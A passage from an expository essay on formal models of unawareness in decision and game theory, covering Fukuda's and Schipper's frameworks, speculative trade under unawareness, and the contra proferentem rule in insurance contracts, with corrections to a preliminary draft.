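Her preferences can still reveal how she feels about x under this restriction. We fix what a bet gives her in the four describable states and vary what it gives her in the other five. We set the utility of success at 1 and the utility of failure at 0. If she is indifferent between receiving x in those five states and receiving a lottery that gives success with probability 0.3 and failure otherwise, then x has utility 0.3. If she considers x worse than failure, we look for a lottery between success and x that she considers as good as failure. An axiom called separability requires her ranking to be the same whatever the bet gives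 her in the describable states, so x has a single utility. Her choices also reveal the probability she assigns to each state.

Suppose she thinks that the old medication succeeds with probability 0.6 and holds no surprises, while the new one succeeds with probability 0.7, fails with probability 0.2 and leads to x with probability 0.1. The old medication is worth 0.6 to her, and the new one is worth 0.7 plus a tenth of the utility of x, so she chooses the new one only if the utility of x is above −1. If she is indifferent between certain failure and a lottery that gives success with probability 2/3 and x with probability 1/3, the utility of x is −2. The new medication is then worth 0.5, and she stays with the old one although the new one is more likely to succeed. In the same authors' earlier model, which has no x, the states could not distinguish a medication that may hold surprises from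 one that does not.

Sentence 2 describes this patient, since she assigns a probability of 0.1 to the states with an unforeseen consequence. Sentence 1 corresponds to a probability of 1. Allowing degrees of confidence is an advantage over the logics, in which an agent either knows something or does not. But x covers only consequences of her own actions, so she cannot express a suspicion that there are unknown things she will never encounter.

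The model has only one agent, the patient. A state specifies what each medication does but not what anyone is aware of. The patient would make the same choices whether nobody knew of the side effect or every oncologist did, provided that her probabilities and her attitude to x stayed the same. Sentences 3 and 4 therefore cannot be expressed in this model or in Walker's, which also has only one agent.

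### Two specialists and one catch-all

We could try to add other people by including statements such as "the oncologist is aware of something under x" and "the geneticist is aware of something under x". These would be enough for sentence 3. Sentence 4 also requires that the two specialists are not both aware of any one thing that is new to the practitioner.

Suppose that in one case both specialists are aware of the same new drug and of nothing else new to the practitioner. In a second case, the oncologist is aware of a new drug and the geneticist of a new test. Both added statements are true in both cases, but the practitioner needs one referral in the first and two in the second. Adding "both are aware of x" does not distinguish the cases, because x is a label for everything not on the practitioner's list rather than for a particular thing.

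The relative awareness operator does distinguish these two cases. If both specialists are aware of the same things, R₂₃ and R₃₂ are true, and otherwise they are false. But it fails when the specialists' awareness overlaps only in part. Take two models with one state each, in which p is true and the agents are aware of the following propositions:

| | Practitioner | Oncologist | Geneticist |
|---|---|---|---|
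| Model M | p | p, q | p, r |
| Model N | p | p, q, d | p, r, d |

The language is {p, q, r} in M and {p, q, r, d} in N. Sentence 4 is true in M. In N it is false, because both specialists are aware of d and the practitioner is not. Yet the two models agree on every formula that contains no primitive proposition other than p:

- All three agents are aware of p.
- None of them is aware of everything, so C₁, C₂ and C₃ are false.
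- Each specialist is aware of everything the practitioner is aware of, so R₁₂ and R₁₃ are true.
- R₂₁, R₃₁, R₂₃ and R₃₂ are false.
- There is only one state, so implicit knowledge is the same as truth.

The practitioner is aware only of formulas of this kind, so he explicitly knows the same things in M and N. No formula he is aware of can express sentence 4.

The operators can still show him that sentence 4 is false. If he knows that the geneticist is aware of everything the oncologist is aware of, one referral to the geneticist covers all the new ideas. We could also add an operator for "agent 1 is aware of everything that agents 2 and 3 are both aware of", which is true in M and false in N. With more specialists, we would need more such operators, whereas quantifiers can express all of these statements. Schipper calls the models of Ågotnes and Alechina, of Walker, and of Karni and Vierø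 "not sufficiently expressive". That is right about sentence 4, but the relative awareness operator expresses the practitioner's reason for making a single referral.

### Giving up AU introspection

*Unawareness without AU Introspection* (Fukuda 2021) drops AU introspection, the condition that an agent who is unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it. The model contains only events, and "there is" can remain a union of events, as in the first section. In that section, the three conditions on unawareness, together with monotonicity and truth, kept an agent from knowing that she is unaware of something. Without AU introspection, this result no longer follows. According to *Representing Unawareness on State Spaces* (Fukuda 2018), an agent who faces infinitely many objects of knowledge may know that there is an event she is unaware of, although she cannot know this of any particular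 event.

If unawareness of E means not knowing E and not knowing that one does not know it, then KU introspection follows without further assumptions. An agent who knew that she was unaware of E would know that she does not know E, but if she is unaware of E, she does not know this.

The number of states matters when an agent's knowledge comes from a possibility correspondence, whatever she knows is true, and she knows what she knows. If the model is finite, she cannot know that she is unaware of something. Among the states she considers possible, there is a state t in which she considers as few states possible as in any of the others. In every state she considers possible in t, she considers the same states possible as in t. In t she therefore knows, of every event, whether she knows it, so she is aware of everything. Since she considers t possible, she cannot rule out that she is aware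 of everything. In the Watson example, t is the state with the human intruder.

In an infinite model there may be no such state. Suppose that in state n exactly n new drugs have come onto the market. The practitioner notices every launch but, like Watson, concludes nothing when there is none, so in state n he considers state n and every higher state possible. He does not know that there have been at least n+1 launches, because that is false. He also does not know that he does not know it, because he considers state n+1 possible, where he would know it. So in every state he is unaware of some event and knows that there is one. The event differs from state to state, so he never knows which one it is. Sentence 1 is true in every state. Rathke's proof that an agent cannot know ¬K(Ω) does not contradict this, because here the practitioner always knows Ω.

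Sentence 2 needs only the Watson example. In the silent state, Watson considers it possible that he is in a state where he is aware of everything, and also that he is in the silent state itself, where he is not. So he does not know whether there is something he is unaware of.

Sentences 3 and 4 can also be true. Suppose that in state n of the infinite model the oncologist can rule out every odd number above n, and the geneticist every even number above n. For any odd number m above n, the oncologist knows that the number of launches is not m, and the practitioner is unaware of this event. The same holds for the geneticist and even numbers. Any event the practitioner is unaware of in state n contains all sufficiently high numbers but lacks some number that is at least n. A specialist is aware of such an event only if it contains every number she considers possible. If both specialists were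 aware of it, it would contain every number from n upwards, and the practitioner would know it and so be aware of it. The specialists are therefore never both aware of an event he is unaware of. This holds in every state, so he knows it, and sentences 3 and 4 are true.

A single state space can thus make each of the four sentences true without objects or formulas, but "unaware" no longer means lacking a conception. By KU introspection, the practitioner never knows that he is unaware of E, so the event that he does not know this contains all states. He knows that event, which counts as being aware of his own unawareness of E. AU introspection therefore fails whenever he is unaware of anything. He is also unaware that there have been *at least* n+1 launches but aware that there may have been *exactly* n+1, because he never knows the exact number and knows that he does not. Nobody could have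 a conception of the second event without a conception of the first. He lacks a conclusion he could have drawn from silence, whereas the unawareness that sends a patient to an oncologist is a lack of conception.

Schipper considers weaker notions of unawareness worth exploring but replies that awareness of unawareness does not require one. As in Board and Chung's model, AU introspection restricts only thoughts about particular events. An agent can still have the general thought that she is unaware of something, provided that this thought is an event of its own and not a union of the particular ones. Schipper's model, which quantifies over events, allows this even with a few states.

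## Schipper's quantification over events

In an unawareness structure, the event W₁ stands for "there is something I am unaware of", but only someone who is aware of everything can be aware of it. Schipper keeps the spaces and the definitions of knowledge and awareness, and adds a new kind of event so that "there is something I am unaware of" can be expressed in a poor space, even though the things it is about may belong to richer spaces.

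Schipper wrote *Interactive Awareness of Unawareness* for a lecture at the 2021 conference on Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge. The July 2022 draft is marked "Preliminary & Incomplete" and contains slips, some of which affect the results. No published version has followed. UC Davis' *The Unawareness Bibliography* (2025) lists the paper as an unpublished manuscript from 2021, and the *Research* page of Schipper's website still lists it as a working paper.

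### Statements one cannot yet understand

Schipper uses the legend that the Inuit have many words for snow. A German hears an Inuit say "Today we got muruaneq", a word for soft, deep snow. The German cannot say in which situations this would be true, and may not even recognise it as a claim that could be true or false, but he realises there is something he does not understand. As an undergraduate in Bonn, Schipper felt the same way when he listened to famous economic theorists in seminars.

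The model represents this by giving each state s a domain of discourse, Dom(s), which is the set of events that "every x" and "there is an x" range over in s. It follows three rules:

- Dom(s) consists of all the events that some space of the structure can express.
- It contains at least the events that the space of s can express, and possibly more.
- A poorer version of a state never has a larger domain than the state itself.

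In the most expressive space T, the domain therefore always contains every event.

The small structure from the section on Heifetz and colleagues has an upper space T with the states q (the new drug would help) and ¬q, and a lower space L with the single state b. The practitioner considers only b possible. We add only Dom(b), which contains all six events of the structure, including [q]. The drug still cannot be described at b, and [q] has no truth value there, but "something" can now refer to [q].

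### Quantified events and the lifting step

An event operator is a rule that turns one or more events into an event. Negation, knowledge and awareness are operators on one event, and conjunction is an operator on two. "It rains, and x" is also an operator, and whatever we build from it requires the vocabulary for rain.

For an operator E and a space S, the event ∀ₛx E(x) means "given S, every x is such that E(x)". To find out whether a state s of S belongs to it, we have to check E(F) for every event F in Dom(s). But s may be too poor for E(F) to have a truth value there, so we first lift s to a richer space:

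1. Find the least expressive space that can express E(F) for every F in Dom(s).
2. Take all the versions of s in that space, meaning all the states there that project to s.
3. Include s if E(F) is true in all these versions for every F in Dom(s).

The quantified event consists of the states of S that satisfy this condition and all their richer versions, so its base-space is S. "There is" is defined as usual, with ∃ₛx E(x) being ¬∀ₛx ¬E(x). A state s belongs to this event if s has at least one version in which E(F) is true for at least one F in Dom(s).

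In the small structure, the practitioner is unaware of [q] in both q and ¬q. These are the two versions of b, and [q] is in Dom(b), so b belongs to ∃ₗx U₁(x), where the subscript stands for L. The event therefore contains all three states. He always knows Ω, so he knows this event everywhere, and sentence 1 is true. He still does not know U₁([q]), because that event has its base in T.

Quantifying from T gives W₁ again, since ∃ₜx U₁(x) is the plain disjunction of U₁(x) over all events x. The argument that nobody can know W₁ does not apply to ∃ₗx U₁(x), because knowing it requires knowing only the tautology of L, which the practitioner knows.

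### Why "there might exist"

Schipper reads ∃ₛx E(x) as "given S, there might exist an x such that E(x)". He justifies this reading with a variant of the small structure in which the practitioner hears about the drug only if it fails. In ¬q the practitioner is aware of the drug and knows the state, while in q and in b he considers only b possible. He is thus unaware of [q] in one version of b (q) and aware of it in the other (¬q), so b does not determine whether there is anything he is unaware of. Under the definition, there is something he is unaware of in b, because one such version is enough.

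A stricter "there is" would require every version of b to contain something he is unaware of. In b it would then be false that there is something he is unaware of, and he would know this. Schipper finds this imprudent, since the practitioner should be able to allow for the possibility that he is unaware of something. If we defined "every" from the strict "there is", it would also become too weak, meaning only "it might be that every x".

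The two readings coincide if each state has exactly one version in each richer space. They also coincide in the small structure we started with, because the practitioner is unaware of the drug in both versions of b.

### Doubt about whether there is anything more

Schipper's Example 1 makes sentence 2 true with two lower states, b₁ and b₀, that describe nothing and differ only in their domains. Dom(b₁) contains every event of the structure, and Dom(b₀) contains only those that L can express. State q projects to b₁ and ¬q projects to b₀. In every state, the practitioner considers both b₁ and b₀ possible.

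- In b₁, the domain contains [q]. The only version of b₁ in the upper space is q, and there he is unaware of [q]. So ∃ₗx U₁(x) = {b₁, q}.
- In b₀, he is aware of everything in the domain. So ∀ₗx A₁(x) = {b₀, ¬q}.
- He considers both b₁ and b₀ possible, so he knows neither of these events in any state.

Sentence 2 is therefore true in all four states, and he knows this. He also has the question in mind, because it requires only the vocabulary of L.

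The definition above comes from the draft's appendix and gives the results that Schipper reports. The draft's main text defines the quantified event slightly differently and tests the richer versions of the states of S separately. In Example 1, that definition would exclude ¬q from ∀ₗx A₁(x), because the domain in ¬q contains [q]. Only b₀ would be left, and {b₀} is not an event.

### What others are aware of

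Example 2 adds the oncologist, who always knows which state she is in. The states and domains are as in Example 1, but the practitioner can now tell b₁ from b₀. He considers only b₁ possible in q and b₁, and only b₀ possible in ¬q and b₀.

∃ₗx (U₁(x) and A₂(x)) is the event that there might exist something he is unaware of and she is aware of. It equals {b₁, q}, because in q he is unaware of [q] and she is aware of it. In b₁ and q, he considers only b₁ possible, so he knows this event, and sentence 3 is true. The event is also common knowledge between them.

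Both introspection properties hold. Agent 1 never knows U₁([q]), which has its base in T, and in both upper states he is unaware of being unaware of [q]. So in q he is unaware of [q], unaware of this unawareness, and yet knows that there might exist something he is unaware of. For this last event the draft has "is aware" instead of "knows", but he is also aware of the general question in ¬q, so only "knows" gives the printed result, {q}.

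Example 4 is sentence 4. It uses the earlier structure with two drugs, p and q, in which each specialist is aware of one of them. The poorest of its four spaces has a single state b, and the only addition is that Dom(b) contains all events. The third rule on domains then gives every other state the full domain too. The practitioner considers only b possible, and three things hold in all four versions of b in the richest space:

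- He is unaware of [p], and the oncologist is aware of it.
- He is unaware of [q], and the geneticist is aware of it.
- An event that both specialists are aware of must be expressible in both their spaces. It is then expressible in the poorest space as well, so he is aware of it.

Sentence 4 is therefore true in every state and is common knowledge among the three doctors. The practitioner also knows that there might be something none of them is aware of, because the conjunction of [p] and [q] can be expressed only in the richest space. If we quantified over objects instead of events, each of the two drugs would be familiar to somebody, and there would be no third thing that all of them are unaware of.

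Event operators can include knowledge as well as awareness, so the practitioner can also compare what the experts know. In Example 3, one expert is aware of q and knows whether it is true. The other is aware of both p and q but does not know whether either is true. The draft misprints some subscripts, but the calculation shows that a person unaware of both p and q can know that the second expert is aware of more and that the first knows something the second does not. Schipper calls the first a specialist and the second a generalist. A patient might want to see the generalist to find out which questions to ask, and the specialist to have one of them answered.

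### The Barcan properties

The Barcan property lets us move an operator from inside "every" to outside it. It holds for awareness in all these structures, so if for every x she is aware of E(x), then she is aware of the general statement that E(x) holds for every x. The domain in a state of S contains all the events that S can express, so the premise implies that she is aware of all of them. The general statement has base-space S, so she is aware of it as well.

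The converse fails, as the model requires. If it held, anyone aware of a general statement would be aware of each of its instances. Someone unaware of an event would then never be aware that there might be something she is unaware of. W₁ had this defect in the original structures. In Example 1, the practitioner in b₁ is aware of the general statement but unaware of its instance about [q].

For knowledge, the Barcan property can fail. Schipper writes that Example 1 satisfies it trivially because the practitioner knows only Ω, but the property fails there. In b₀, he is aware of every x in the domain. For each such x, the event that he is aware of x is Ω, so he knows it. But he does not know that he is aware of every x, because he considers b₁ possible. The same failure occurs in the revised logic of Halpern and Rêgo, and sentence 2 requires it.

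The draft also claims that the property holds if no state that the agent considers possible has a domain containing something that the domain of the present state lacks. Schipper rejects this condition as a general assumption because it would rule out uncertainty about the domain. The condition is not sufficient either. Take three upper states t₁, t₂ and t₃ and two lower states, l₁ with the single version t₁, and l₂ with the versions t₂ and t₃. Let every domain contain all events. In t₁ and t₂ the agent considers t₁ and t₂ possible, and in the other three states she considers l₁ and l₂ possible. These choices meet all five conditions on possibility correspondences.

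In t₁, the only version of l₁, she is aware of every event and knows of each one that she is aware of it, so in l₁ it is true that for every x she knows she is aware of x. But in l₁ she considers l₂ possible, and in t₃, one version of l₂, she is unaware of everything that only the upper space can express. So in l₁ she does not know that she is aware of every x. The draft's proof wrongly assumes that what she considers possible in t₁ includes every version of the lower states. The proof is correct if each state has only one version in each richer space.

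Halpern and Rêgo's weaker Barcan axiom concerns an agent who, for each x, is either unaware of x or knows that x has the property. The draft has "and" instead of "or", which makes the axiom hold trivially, because no one can be unaware of an event and know a statement about it. With "or", the axiom is not trivial, but it holds in Example 1. Their axiom about an agent who is unaware of everything is trivial here, because everyone is aware of Ω.

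### Aware of everything and unaware of the drug

In Example 1, the practitioner is unaware of [q] in both upper states. Yet the upper state ¬q also belongs to ∀ₗx A₁(x), the event that he is aware of everything. So in ¬q he is both aware of everything and unaware of some event.

This is not a formal contradiction, because the quantified event has its base in L. State ¬q belongs to it only because its poorer version b₀ does, and in b₀ the domain does not contain [q]. Quantifying from T gives the opposite result, because the domain then contains every event. So ∃ₜx U₁(x) is {q, ¬q}, and in ¬q there is something he is unaware of. Schipper notes that when events are quantified at different spaces, neither has to contain the other. The results can also differ in the other direction. If the practitioner hears about the drug only when it fails, then in ¬q he is aware of everything, but with quantification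 from L he also knows there that there might exist something he is unaware of.

We may therefore infer an instance from "every x" at L only for events that L can express. This rule is sensible for someone limited to L's vocabulary, but the oncologist has a richer one. In Example 2 she knows in ¬q both that the practitioner is unaware of the drug and that, given L, he is aware of everything. He also knows in ¬q that he is aware of everything, given L. Walker's social worker Eunice was in a similar position, but Walker's model classifies her conviction as a false belief, whereas the practitioner's counts as knowledge here.

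A better choice of states does not remove the problem. Let G be the event "there might exist something I am unaware of", quantified from a space whose vocabulary the practitioner has. Suppose, as sentence 2 requires, that he considers possible a state b₁ where G is true and a state b₀ where G is false. Suppose also that in every state of T, G is true if and only if he is unaware of some event there.

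1. Let t be a version of b₀ in T. G is false in t too, because an event and its negation contain all richer versions of their states. So in t he is aware of everything.
2. The states he considers possible in t therefore belong to T. Projections preserve knowledge, so the poorer versions of these states are exactly the states he considers possible in b₀, and b₁ is one of them.
3. In t he thus considers possible some version t′ of b₁. By stationarity he considers the same states possible in t′, so he is aware of everything there too.
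4. But G is true in b₁ and hence in t′, so in t′ he is unaware of something, which contradicts step 3.

So whenever sentence 2 is true of someone who has the question in mind, G gives the wrong answer in some state of T. The other three sentences do not have this problem. In the small structure with one lower state and in Example 4, the quantified events agree with the facts in every state of T.

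The difficulty comes from the rule that a domain contains at least what its state can express. In T, the domain is always full, so anyone who is aware of everything there also knows that he is. The models of Halpern and Rêgo and of Board and Chung allow a practitioner who has thought of everything and still wonders whether he has, because in some complete states there is less to be aware of. To represent him, a state of T would need a domain that leaves out events the state can express. Schipper remarks that one would put a god's possibility sets in the most expressive space.

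In Example 1, each space has two states, so the lower domain also contains more than L can express exactly when the drug would help. These two matters are unrelated, and linking them has an odd effect in Example 2 on the implicit knowledge that Schipper derives from the states of T. In q, the practitioner considers only b₁ possible, and q is the only version of b₁, so he implicitly knows that the drug would help, although he has never heard of it. Using four upper states would separate the two matters, because b₁ and b₀ would each have one version in which the drug would help and one in which it would fail. The conflict between G and the facts would remain.

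A footnote in the draft suggests also assuming, for some applications, that the states whose domain contains given events form an event, so that people can reason about the domain. Example 1 violates this assumption. The domain contains [q] at the states q, ¬q and b₁, but an event with base {b₁} would leave out ¬q, and one that includes both b₁ and ¬q would also have to include b₀.

### Whether every statement makes sense to somebody

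Under the first rule on domains, everything in a domain is an event of some space, so it has a clear meaning at some level of awareness. Schipper points out that this holds in every state and is therefore implicitly common knowledge. So even a person who does not understand a statement implicitly knows that it is not nonsense.

This matters little for the referral, since the practitioner presumes that the oncologist's ideas make sense, but it fits the German less well. He might wonder whether "muruaneq" is a real word or whether the speaker is teasing him. The model can make him unsure whether the domain contains anything beyond his own vocabulary, as in Example 1. But if he is certain that there are many things he has no conception of, and doubts only whether this one word means anything, the model cannot represent his doubt, because he cannot single out the statement he has just heard.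 By KU introspection, he cannot know of that particular event that he is unaware of it. Someone who has heard the word can at least ask what it means, so the model does not fully capture the snow example.

With domains, the part of the lattice at and below an agent's space is no longer an unawareness structure by itself, because Dom(b₁) contains events that are sets of upper states. When we describe what the practitioner has in mind, we have to read these events as placeholders, like Halpern and Rêgo's labels.

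### Work that followed the draft

The draft ends with Schipper's plans to derive the structures from a formal language with axioms, compare them with the other frameworks, and add probabilities, games and learning. Holder's *Economist Receives Army Grant to Apply Game Theory to ‘Unknown Unknowns’* reports that the US Army Research Office gave Schipper $427,000 for a project called "Interactive Reasoning in Games with Awareness of Unawareness". Schipper described the logic behind it as computable and named procurement contracts as an application. The draft contains no axiom system, so there is nothing yet to test for decidability.

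Procurement is also the main example in later work that uses only the ordinary lattice. Pram and Schipper (2025), in *Mechanism Design under Unawareness*, consider bidders who are aware of different cost items. One bidder is aware of items a and b, and another of b and c. A mediator collects their bids and announces that a, b and c all matter. Each bidder must then extend his bid to all three items without changing the costs he has already reported. The first bidder, who put a at 23 and b at 41, might add 16 for c, for a total of 80. The process stops when nobody wants to add anything. With suitable payments, each bidder does best by reporting truthfully at every stage, whatever the others do.

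The buyer cannot describe an outcome she has no conception of, but she can commit in advance to choosing an efficient outcome, whatever it turns out to be. Her commitment resembles "there is something I am unaware of" in that it refers to no particular thing. The model does not require her or the bidders to suspect that anything is missing, so it does not use quantified events.

### The four sentences

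With quantification from the poorest space, all four sentences can be true of someone who has the relevant question in mind. To make sentences 1 and 3 true in all three states, it is enough to give the single lower state of the small structure a full domain and add an oncologist who knows the state. Sentence 4 needs the four spaces of Example 4.

Sentence 2 is true throughout Example 1, but only as a description of how things look to the practitioner. An economist can use it to work out what such a person would do, but has to quantify from T to find out whether the practitioner's doubt is justified.

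The practitioner can also be certain that there is something he is unaware of but uncertain whether the oncologist is aware of it, because her awareness may differ between the states he considers possible. In Schipper's model, as in those of Halpern and Rêgo and of Board and Chung, everybody is aware of the general question when it is put in the vocabulary of the poorest space. When it is put in the vocabulary of a richer space S, only people who are aware of everything S can express are aware of the question. A person may therefore be aware, given L, that there might be something she is unaware of, but be unaware of the same question given S.

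## Speculative trade and the reading of contracts

Economists ask whether people will trade merely because each has thought of something the other has not, and how a court should read a contract when one party did not understand what the other had written. The frameworks lead to different answers to both questions, mostly because only some allow for people who suspect that they are missing something.

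### The owner and the buyer

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper give a standard example of trade under unawareness, which Schipper restates in his handbook chapter. A firm is worth $100 per share as things stand. Its owner is aware of a possible lawsuit that would lower the value by $20, but does not know whether it will be brought. A potential buyer is aware of a possible innovation that would raise the value by $20, but does not know whether it will succeed. The owner is unaware of the innovation, the buyer is unaware of the lawsuit, and each knows that the other is unaware. The buyer offers $100 per share.

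Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey's 1982 no-trade theorem concerns traders who have the same prior probabilities and differ only in what they have learned since. If it is common certainty that both are willing to trade (both are certain of it, certain that both are certain, and so on), neither expects to gain from the trade.

Suppose that the lawsuit and the innovation are independent and each has probability one half. An unawareness structure for this example has four spaces, one each for describing both matters, only the lawsuit, only the innovation, and neither. The owner thinks only states in the lawsuit space are possible. A share is worth $80 or $100 there, so he expects it to be worth $90. The buyer reasons in the innovation space, where a share is worth $100 or $120, so she expects $110. At a price of $100, both expect to gain $10 per share.

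The owner believes that the buyer has thought of nothing that affects the price. He therefore places her in the poorest space, where a share is worth exactly $100, and concludes that she is willing to trade but indifferent. She thinks the same of him. Each also believes that the other takes both of them to be indifferent. It is therefore common certainty that both are willing to trade at $100, even though each strictly prefers to trade.

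The two traders share a common prior, which assigns probabilities to the states of the richest space. Each poorer space inherits its probabilities from there. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2013) write in *Unawareness, beliefs, and speculative trade* that a common prior is too weak to rule out speculative trade in all states. The example needs only unawareness, not awareness of unawareness, because neither trader suspects that he or she is missing anything.

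### Why a strict preference cannot be common certainty

Heifetz and colleagues also prove that a weaker version of the no-trade theorem still holds. Under a common prior, it cannot be common certainty that both traders *strictly* prefer to trade. *Speculative Trade under Unawareness* (Meier and Schipper, 2014) extends the theorem to infinite models. In that version, if x₁ < x₂, there is no state in which it is common certainty that the owner expects a share to be worth at most x₁ and the buyer expects it to be worth at least x₂.

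The proof works by descending through the spaces:

1. Suppose there are states in which this is common certainty. Among the spaces that contain such states, choose one with no poorer space below it that also contains them.
2. In such a state, each trader is certain that the matter is common certainty. The states she considers possible are therefore also of this kind, and they lie in the chosen space or a poorer one. By the choice of space, they cannot lie in a poorer one.
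3. Both traders thus reason in the same space, and the classical argument applies. Weighted by the prior, the owner's expectations average out to the mean value of a share in these states, which must be at most x₁. The buyer's expectations average out to the same mean, which must be at least x₂. This is impossible, since x₁ < x₂.

If x₁ and x₂ are both $100, the descent in the example ends in the poorest space, where both traders expect $100 and there is no contradiction. Traders who differ in awareness can therefore strictly prefer to trade in richer spaces, provided that everybody is at least willing to trade in the poorest one. In infinite models, Meier and Schipper have to assume that the descent ends. Otherwise one trader could think the other less aware, and think that the other thinks him less aware still, and so on without end.

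Meier and Schipper conclude that arbitrarily small transaction costs rule out speculation. This is true only if the traders insist on common certainty that both are willing to trade. If the trade costs each side $1 per share, the owner receives $99 for a share he values at $90, and the buyer pays $101 for a share she values at $110. If a broker asked each of them separately, both would sign, although the costs would make each expect the other to refuse.

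The buyer's signature should then puzzle the owner, because nobody in his model would pay $101. A sensible owner would conclude that she has thought of something he has not. Grant and Quiggin, in *Inductive Reasoning About Unawareness*, argue that people reach this conclusion by induction, from their own past discoveries and from the limits they see in other people's awareness. They show that under the standard logical treatment of belief and awareness, a player cannot believe that there are propositions he is unaware of. According to Meier and Schipper, Grant and Quiggin applied this to the owner and the buyer and suggested that the suspicion of being unaware of something, together with a principle of precaution, may make both reluctant to trade.

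### Traders who suspect that they are missing something

An unawareness structure cannot represent a suspicious owner, because nobody in it can know that there is something they are unaware of. In the Journal of Mechanism and Institution Design, Board and Chung study speculative trade with their own structures, in which people can know that there are objects they are unaware of. A trader's expected gain is an average over all the states she considers possible, including states that contain objects she is unaware of. The event that she expects to gain can be described without naming any particular object, so everybody is aware of it.

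If no trader has false beliefs and each knows what she does and does not believe, the classical theorem holds unchanged. For example, suppose the possible lawsuit and the possible innovation both exist in all four states, and both traders consider all four states possible. The owner is aware only of the lawsuit, but he knows that there is something else, and his probabilities already allow for what it might add to the price. He and the buyer both expect $100, so at that price neither strictly prefers to trade. It is a strong assumption that the owner is so well informed about something he cannot name. The example in the previous subsections implicitly assumes the opposite, that he gives no weight to anything he has not thought of.

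Traders with false beliefs may speculate even in models without unawareness. Board and Chung ask whether they will if their only mistakes concern their own awareness. They define two attitudes. A trader who *lives in denial* always believes that there is nothing she is unaware of, and a trader who *lives in paranoia* always believes that there is something. The conditions for denial are:

- She is aware only of things that really exist.
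- In every state she considers possible, she is aware of everything that exists there.
- If she is in fact aware of everything, then she has no false beliefs at all and knows her own beliefs.

For paranoia, "unaware of something" replaces "aware of everything" in the second and third conditions. In both cases, traders must also know what they are aware of. Board and Chung show that if traders share a prior and either all live in denial or all live in paranoia, it cannot be common belief that everyone strictly expects to gain.

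The owner and the buyer can illustrate denial. The nine states of the four spaces can serve as the states of one object-based structure. Both the possible lawsuit and the possible innovation exist in four of them, only one of the two exists in another four, and neither exists in the last. When both exist, the owner considers possible only the two states with just the lawsuit, and the buyer only the two with just the innovation. As before, the owner expects $90 and the buyer expects $110. But in the states the owner considers possible, the buyer thinks only about the firm as it stands, so she expects $100 and would not gain from trading. It is therefore not common belief that both strictly prefer to trade. The denial result needs no awareness of unawareness, since it is the theorem of Heifetz and colleagues in another form.

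To prove both results, Board and Chung generalise the classical theorem. Their version holds if nobody errs in some set of states and, in every other state, someone believes that the true state is in that set, or believes that someone believes it, and so on. In the example, that set is the single state where neither the lawsuit nor the innovation exists. They argue that denial and paranoia both guarantee this condition. A mistaken trader in denial considers possible only states with fewer objects, and a mistaken trader in paranoia considers possible only states with more, so in a finite model a chain of such mistakes must end in a state where nobody errs.

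The argument has a gap, because it assumes that if one trader makes no mistake in the states he considers possible, then nobody else does either. The result still holds for denial, and the proof is similar to the descent through spaces. Among the states where it is common belief that everyone expects to gain, we can choose those with a smallest set of objects. Nobody can be mistaken in these states, since a mistaken trader would consider states with even fewer objects possible. The classical theorem then gives a contradiction.

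The result fails for paranoia. Suppose the firm faces one lawsuit in state s and two in state t. The states are equally likely, and a share is worth $120 in s and $90 in t.

- The owner has heard of the first lawsuit and is convinced that there is something else. In both states he considers only t possible, so he expects $90.
- The buyer has heard of neither lawsuit. She rightly believes that there is something she is unaware of but cannot tell s from t, so she expects $105.

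The owner and the buyer both meet all the conditions for paranoia. The owner errs only in s, where he is aware of everything. At a price of $100, both strictly expect to gain in both states, so it is common belief that they do. They trade because the buyer considers s possible, and in s the owner is mistaken. The result is restored if, in each state, either every trader is unaware of something or none is.

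In this model, suspicious traders without false beliefs don't speculate. Speculation becomes possible when a trader's suspicion is unfounded and the other trader has a different view of how much there is to know. Stating this case requires the concept of awareness of unawareness.

### Reading a contract against its drafter

Under the rule of *contra proferentem*, courts often read an ambiguous contract term against the party who drafted it. The first Restatement of Contracts, an American treatise of 1932, sets out the rule, and courts apply it widely to insurance. Since Francis Bacon, its defenders have argued that it makes drafters write more clearly. In *Carolina Care Plan v. McKenzie* (2007), an American court added that the rule counters the temptation to write vague policies and then interpret them against claimants.

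Board and Chung think this defence misses the point. If a clearer policy is worth more to the customer, he will pay a higher premium for it whatever rule the court follows. They think the rule is useful because it lets the insurer write policies that a customer will accept even if he does not understand them.

In their model, a risk-neutral insurer drafts a policy for a risk-averse customer. The customer's income is $1 in some states and $0 in the others, and he wants insurance against the $0 states. The policy cannot mention his income, perhaps because a court could not verify it. It has to apply predicates to named things, as in "the basement is flooded", to describe when payment is due. The insurer must pay unless she can prove in court that the circumstances it describes do not hold.

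The names are clear, but each predicate has two readings, and different parts of society accept different ones. Under *contra proferentem*, the insurer pays if the circumstances hold on either reading. Board and Chung compare this with a rule that favours the drafter, under which the insurer pays only if they hold on both.

Suppose the basement has deep water in state w₁ and only a damp floor in state w₂. Everyone agrees that the basement is flooded in w₁, but only some people would say so of w₂. A policy against flooding pays in both states under *contra proferentem*, and only in w₁ under the opposite rule. A policy that pays if the basement is *not* flooded pays in w₂ under *contra proferentem* and never under the opposite rule. The parties can therefore write a policy that pays exactly when the customer has a loss only under the opposite rule if the loss occurs just in w₁, and the reverse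 holds if it occurs just in w₂.

This symmetry is general. Whenever a sentence triggers payment in a set of states under one rule, its negation triggers payment in all the other states under the other rule. The two rules therefore let the parties describe equally many sets of states, and neither is systematically better. If both parties are aware of the same things, ambiguity alone does not justify *contra proferentem*.

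### What the signatory suspects

Board and Chung then assume that the insurer is aware of everything, while the customer is aware only of his own income. The outcome depends on why he is unaware. If the things in the policy had slipped his mind, reading it reminds him of them. He can then evaluate it as the insurer does, and the rules are symmetric again. Board and Chung note that other authors had considered only this case.

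But a customer can also read a policy without learning what it covers. Pet insurance policies list diseases such as balanoposthitis, tracheobronchitis and leptospirosis, which most owners have never heard of. Such an owner can see how many diseases a policy covers, but he cannot tell apart policies that differ only in the names. He knows that the insurer can, so he expects her to have chosen the diseases that cost her least to cover.

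He can still reasonably accept some policies, as Board and Chung show with an example in which the predicate is unambiguous. Three states are equally likely, and he is unaware of two real things. One has the property named in the policy in w₁ and w₂, and the other has it only in w₁. In the printed example he has a loss in w₁ and w₂, but the condition given for the premium fits a loss in w₁ alone, so we assume he has a loss only in w₁.

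He knows there are two such things and how often each has the property, but not what they are. Whichever one the policy names, it pays at least in w₁. If his utility is the square root of his income, his expected utility without insurance is 2/3, and he will pay up to 5/9 of a dollar for a policy that pays $1. The insurer names the thing that has the property only in w₁, so she pays out 1/3 of a dollar on average, and he is fully insured by a policy he does not understand. She has no reason to name something that does not exist, because she could not prove in court that it lacks the property and would have to pay in every state.

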